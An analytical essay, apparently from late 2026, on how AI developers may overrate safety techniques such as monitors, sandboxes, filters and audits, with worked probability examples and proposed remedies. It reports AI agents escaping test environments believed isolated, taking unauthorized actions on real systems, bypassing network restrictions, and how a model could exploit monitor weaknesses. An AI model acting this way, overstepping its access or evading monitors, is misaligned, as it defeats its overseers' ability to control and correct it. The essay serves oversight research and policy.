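| The same benchmark with long harmless text before and after | 5% | 32% |

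Anthropic thinks the last test is less like its own setup, in which the monitor runs many times on each transcript. It also thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to discover the best strategy unaided. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the protection depends partly on what the model doesn't know. Someone who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate *p*.

The monitor also produces too many alarms for people to read, so a second stage discards about 95% of them. When Anthropic planted five bad transcripts in a day's traffic, four reached the researchers. If the first stage flags 90% of bad transcripts and the second keeps four-fifths of those, people see only 72%. Five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate. In actual use, the monitor twice detected that the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and neither incident reached a researcher through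 this system.

Anthropic argues that even an imperfect monitor would probably reveal a dangerous model, because a model that attacked once would probably attack again. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and takes each one with probability *q*. It is most likely to attack exactly once if *q* is 1/*n*, and the chance of that is

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

The chance of exactly one attack falls towards 37% as *n* grows. With three or more opportunities, there is therefore at least a 55% chance, rising to about 63%, that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

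More than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks, which is also about 37%. The chance of two or more attacks is only 26%, so at this rate a model that attacks at all is more likely to do it once (58%) than repeatedly (42%). If researchers have an independent 72% chance of noticing each attack, a model that attacks would escape notice altogether about 19% of the time, compared with 28% if it could attack only once. Repeated attempts therefore make detection more likely, but by less than one would expect from the argument. They don't help if the first attack does irreversible harm, and Anthropic accepts that this kind of monitoring doesn't suit such attacks.

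Anthropic also relies on its staff to check the model's work, which they do because they know it makes mistakes. The company expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. If so, staff would check less as models improved, through many small decisions about what to check, and the company might never make a single decision that anyone could review.

### Environments that companies believed were isolated

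Testers sometimes run a model without its safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be. They can do so safely only if the model can't reach real systems, so they go ahead based on their confidence that it is isolated.

In 2026 that confidence proved misplaced at both companies. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI had trusted to be isolated. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator, which left the models with internet access while they ran without their cyber safeguards.

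These are the clearest cases of an overrated safety measure. The companies believed isolation removed nearly all the risk to outsiders, but in these tests it did not. In Anthropic's incidents, the companies were wrong about whether the isolation was in place, which is easier to check than how well a model will behave. If the testers had known, they would probably have fixed the environment and run the same tests a little later, so the belief may have affected when the tests ran more than whether they ran.

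The scan that found the three incidents also relied on Anthropic's beliefs about which environments were isolated, because it covered only transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from environments it had wrongly thought were isolated. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

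Anthropic had some warning that isolation could fail. In April it wrote that its own sandboxes might sometimes have faults that a model as competent as Mythos Preview could use to escape. The model had already bypassed network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes. However, these warnings concerned Anthropic's sandboxes, and the July incidents happened in someone else's.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. This incident was of a different kind because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so nobody had overestimated how isolated the model was.

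Anthropic made a similar mistake about its filters. In April it cited them as a reason for rating the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August it disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it revised that rating too. According to The Next Web, 133 million contractors' chats ran with the bioweapon filters off. A filter can't block requests that never pass through it, however well it performs in tests. Contractors are presumably less likely than the general public to want help with such weapons, so the increase in risk may have been small.

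### Decisions to hold back

Companies have also become more cautious because of safety evidence. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, and paused some of its training in August and September 2026 after incidents with its agents. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and it delayed training its next model. These decisions count against the view that developers will take any safety work as permission to go faster.

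They are consistent with the idea of a deployment threshold, and GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best available evidence that test results affect release decisions. If unfavourable results stopped a release OpenAI was planning, wrongly favourable results would probably have let it go ahead.

The pauses followed incidents that the companies could see. A technique that made failures rarer in tests or harder to notice, but no less dangerous, would remove the reason to pause. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened with a later model. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but a single benchmark can't show whether OpenAI fixed the faults that had worried it in GPT-6.1.

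Keeping a model from the public doesn't necessarily limit its autonomy either. Mythos Preview had wide permissions inside Anthropic while almost nobody outside could use it. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plan to release a more powerful internal model, which it calls "Model 2", but was not slowing development broadly. A company can keep a model internal for other reasons, such as the cost of running it, so withholding Model 2 is weaker evidence of caution than OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

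### Whether the companies would have gone ahead anyway

The cases support the claims that companies rely on safety results when they decide how much freedom to give a model, and that some of those results have been too favourable. Both happened in the same decision with the early versions of Mythos Preview and with the environments that were not isolated. But no rival visibly responded to an overrated technique in any of these cases, and no such technique clearly raised total risk. Anthropic did judge that Mythos Preview posed more risk than its predecessors, but it knew this when it made the model available to partners.

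It is also unclear what the companies would have done without the techniques. Anthropic's earlier practice suggests its staff would have used Mythos Preview anyway. Without auto mode, they might have checked every action carefully, or approved most requests without reading them, which would have been no safer than using auto mode.

OpenAI's long-running model comes closest to a real comparison, because the company switched off access until the new safeguards were ready. But OpenAI had a strong reason to bring back a model that could solve hard research problems. If the monitor had done badly in the replay, the company might have kept the model switched off, improved the monitor, or restored access with shorter sessions. Only people inside OpenAI could know which of these it would have done, and they may not have decided.

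The published cases also can't show how often this kind of evidence misleads developers, because they are an unusual sample. Most came to light because something went visibly wrong and two companies chose to describe it. The sample would leave out overrated techniques that haven't yet failed, as well as most techniques that worked as expected and let a company release something useful at little risk.

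## Measures that bring perceived safety closer to actual safety

In most published cases, a company learned that it had overrated its evidence only after a model misbehaved. Better measurement could reveal such errors earlier, and cautious release rules could limit the damage from those it misses. Laws can also change what developers gain from safety work that only looks effective.

### Outside evaluators

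Outside evaluators can correct *p* before executives act on it if they see enough of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and its own research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. The section also depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.

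Evaluators with access can also test a safeguard by attacking it. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

However, outside investigations can have weaknesses too. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered these agents significantly less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

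In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with editorial independence and roughly the access of an employee. But in early October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that the article didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

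Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, comes close to the promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions.

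Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, although a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

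On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Some of the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
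| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Four months, with limits on which staff it can talk to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

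Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. A critic told NPR that none of the four organizations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

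The restriction on internal-only models matters because some of the most worrying behaviour at OpenAI came from models it hadn't released. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with power over the company could still learn that *p* was too high, but regulators, customers and rivals might not.

### How an audit can mislead

Even an audit can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that a full audit would find 80% of such flaws. If the full audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 17%. A narrow audit that covers only a quarter of the places where the flaw might be would find 20% of such flaws, so a clean result would leave a 44% chance. If the company announces only that independent experts found no serious problem, people may believe the chance of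 a flaw is 17% when it is 44%.

Evaluators can help keep people from overestimating safety by publishing the limits of their work. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also lets the evaluators publicly explain their working conditions. According to thezvi, they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

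A company usually chooses its own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. A law that requires audits, such as the one in Illinois, can prevent a company from skipping them. How much such a law improves *p* still depends on what the auditors can see, who selects them and what they can publish.

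### Tests the developer can't train on

An outside evaluator can expose techniques that raise test scores without making the model safer by writing new test scenarios, keeping them secret from the people who train the model, and using them only after the developer has chosen a technique.

Test questions are hard to keep secret. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record the questions, so the agreement has to forbid training on them. Scores also reveal information, because a developer that submits ten versions can pick the one that happened to score best without reading a question. The evaluator could prevent this by allowing only one submission. Secret tests also don't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. An outside test can also create new dangers if the evaluator sets it up badly, as in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July.

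### Scoring predictions against outcomes

To check its judgement, a developer can record before each release how many incidents it expects, then count how many occur. This works for incidents that are common enough to count, such as serious jailbreaks or agents that exceed their permissions.

Suppose a developer's estimates add up to one incident across all its releases, and five occur. If incidents are independent and the estimates are right, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of at least five is

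1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

The estimates are therefore very probably too low. Two incidents would have shown little, because the chance of two or more is 26%.

The same count can be used to estimate the technique's effectiveness. If the developer expected ten incidents without the technique and one with it, it believed that *p* was 90%. Five incidents suggest that *a* is about 50%, but an estimate from so few incidents is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the technique might remove anywhere from none of the incidents to 84% of them. The estimate also depends on how many incidents would have occurred without the technique, which nobody can observe once it is in use.

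Five incidents with a single cause are weaker evidence than five with separate causes. A developer can make its record look better by searching less hard for incidents, or by defining them so narrowly that few count. Agreeing on the definitions in advance with an outsider who also searches for incidents would help.

A scoring rule can reward honest predictions. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability *f* pays a penalty of (1 − *f*)² if it happens and *f*² if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes that the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

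*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *f* equals *q*. Someone who believes that the risk of an incident is 20% but reports 5% expects a penalty of 0.1825 instead of 0.16. A company that wants to release a profitable model might happily accept that difference, so the score matters only if something depends on it, such as how much weight the board gives to the forecaster's next estimate.

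Forecast scoring can't directly calibrate estimates of rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% per release when the real risk is 1%. The chance of twenty releases without a catastrophe is 98% if the developer is right and 82% if it is wrong, so a clean record is weak evidence about which figure is correct. At the higher rate, it would take 299 releases to have a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe, and the harm would occur before the estimate was corrected. The Brier rule also penalizes such errors very lightly, since reporting 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected penalty.

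Developers can score their predictions about lesser failures that might precede a catastrophe, such as attempts to disable a monitor. A poor record is a good reason to distrust a developer's estimates of worse events. But a developer may predict everyday failures well and still misjudge a kind of attack it has never seen.

### Using the lower bound

A developer can also set a system's autonomy by the lower end of the confidence interval for a safety technique's effect, rather than by the best estimate. A technique that has had little testing then justifies little extra autonomy in the release decision.

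Suppose attacks succeed in 50 of 500 runs without a safeguard and in 8 of 500 with it. The safeguard seems to have removed 84% of the successes and left 16%. For counts *x*₁ and *x*₂ in *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs, the standard error of the logarithm of the remaining share is approximately

√(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 1/*n*₂) = 0.375

and the upper limit on the remaining share, at 95% confidence, is

0.16 × e^(1.645 × 0.375) ≈ 0.30

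So the developer should count on a reduction of 70%. If it needs 80%, as in the first example with a 2% threshold, it would hold the system back. Ten times as many runs with the same success rates would raise the lower bound to just over 80%, so the rule gives the developer a reason to test more.

The rule also reduces the exaggeration from picking the best of several techniques. In the earlier example, ten techniques each removed 30% of the risk, but the winner's measured reduction averaged 45%. With a standard error of 10 points, the winner's lower bound would average about 29%. But each technique's lower bound has a 5% chance of being above the true effect, so with ten independent tests, the winner's bound has a 40% chance of being too high. To reduce that chance to about 5%, the developer would have to require 99.5% confidence for each technique, which would lower the winner's average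 bound to about 20%.

If the real effect is at least as large as the bound, then under the break-even formula a developer that acts on the bound can't increase total risk unless its capability response (ε) is above 1. But a confidence interval covers only random error, so running an unrealistic test ten times as often narrows the interval without correcting the error caused by the test itself. A developer should therefore reduce its estimate further when real use differs from the test. The size of that reduction is a matter of judgement, and a company in a hurry can make it too small.

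### Keeping releases reversible

Reversible releases limit the harm when *p* turns out to be too high. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system if evidence of a serious problem appears.

A developer can release a system to a small share of its customers first. A fault that would cause 100 incidents a month among all customers would cause about one a month among 1% of them. The developer would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one incident in the first month, with a hundredth of the harm expected from a full release. It could then withdraw the system or restrict its permissions.

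Withdrawing a model after an incident does little good if a single incident would be a catastrophe. Withdrawal is also hard once people have downloaded the model or depend on it, and it doesn't undo the leak if an agent has already posted secrets on a public website. If rivals have rushed out their own systems in response, they may not withdraw them just because the first developer withdraws its model. It is therefore safer to decide in advance which events will trigger a withdrawal, and to practise it while few customers are affected.

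### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. In the earlier model of a single developer, doubling the developer's loss from a catastrophe reduces both the capability it chooses and the risk by 29% when ε is 0.5. But liability doesn't change the developer's estimate of how well a safety technique works. If a technique removes 20% of the risk but seems to remove 50%, adopting it still raises risk by 13% from the new, lower level. Together, the liability and the technique reduce risk by 20%.

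So liability can reduce risk without making anybody better informed. As the exposure example showed, though, a sincerely overconfident developer will ignore a penalty it never expects to pay. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company can cover only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe, its own losses give it little reason to care about the rest.

Lawsuits can reveal information because courts may order companies to hand over internal records. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Filing the suit doesn't prove these allegations. The prospect of such cases may also discourage staff from writing down worrying estimates, which would undermine forecast scoring.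 A law could prevent honest forecasts from being used in court while still punishing companies that conceal incidents.

Insurance could provide a second estimate of the risk. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones. But an insurer has no record of past AI catastrophes, and it may rely on the same tests as the developer. If several insurers estimate the risk independently and the developer buys the cheapest policy, it will tend to choose the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. Insurers may also cap what they pay, which would leave the largest disasters only partly covered.

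### Minimum standards

A minimum standard can stop competitors from undercutting one another on safety, but a badly placed standard can make systems less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. The general developer brings the product to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the general developer receives a share δ of the revenue. With the simplest numbers, the payoffs are

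general developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs, so each further improvement by the same company costs more than the last. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25 and the final safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the requirement causes its safety to fall to 0.49. The general developer can now do nothing, knowing that the specialist must meet the requirement alone or leave the market. The specialist still makes a tiny profit by raising safety from 0 to 0.49 on its own, so it does that and no more.

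| Minimum standard | General developer's level | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The middle row keeps the split equal to make the reasoning easier to follow. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies also renegotiate the split. The general developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, and the specialist earns nothing. The final safety is again 0.49.

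A fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but weaker standards can reduce safety more. If the companies split revenue equally, a standard of 0.38 for the specialist alone lowers the final safety level to 0.38, nearly a quarter below the level without regulation. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because the general developer earns more by continuing to invest. A standard somewhat above 0.5 raises safety, though the specialist bears much of the cost. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard on the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

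Standards for both companies can double the final safety and leave both better off. The companies could in principle agree to this themselves, but without standards to enforce the agreement, neither could trust the other to keep it. If the general developer had already invested 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. The general developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without an agreement, so it wouldn't invest the 0.5 in the first place.

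In this model, everyone can measure safety correctly. Overrated techniques would make the weak standard more harmful, a possibility the paper doesn't cover. Suppose that only half of the safety the specialist adds is real, and nobody knows it. Without a rule, the actual safety level is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. With the standard of 0.49 for the specialist alone, it is 0.245, about 35% lower. Standards for both companies would give 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, well below the 1 that the regulator believes it has achieved but twice the level without a rule.

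The model treats safety as a feature that customers pay for, which suits everyday errors better than catastrophes that mostly harm people other than the customers. It also assumes that the regulator can observe whether a product meets the standard. But a standard tied to a fixed benchmark would reward techniques that improve only the score on that benchmark. Regulators could partly avoid this by requiring secret tests at both levels and changing them regularly.

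### The cost of distrusting cheap techniques

The main objection to these measures is that they would delay techniques that work. Techniques that take few resources can be very good, as Chen and colleagues found with several training methods. A lower-bound rule would credit a technique that removes 84% of the risk with removing only 70% until the developer had run many more tests. Meanwhile, a useful system, perhaps one that could help with safety research, might go unreleased, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

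A developer can use a safety technique before tests have shown how well it works. Suppose an existing system carries a 2% risk and a new safeguard actually halves it. If the developer installs the safeguard immediately and leaves the system's capability and autonomy unchanged, the risk falls to 1%, whatever anyone believes about the safeguard. The developer needs to test it only before relying on it to justify a more capable or autonomous system, so testing mostly delays new capability rather than safety improvements.

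This reply is weaker when extra autonomy is the developer's only reason for adopting the technique. For instance, if a filter annoys customers, a company may install it only if it can release something more profitable in return. A regulator could then require the filter without treating it as grounds for release. Developers could also accept weaker evidence for small releases they can quickly reverse, and save the most demanding tests for decisions they can't undo.
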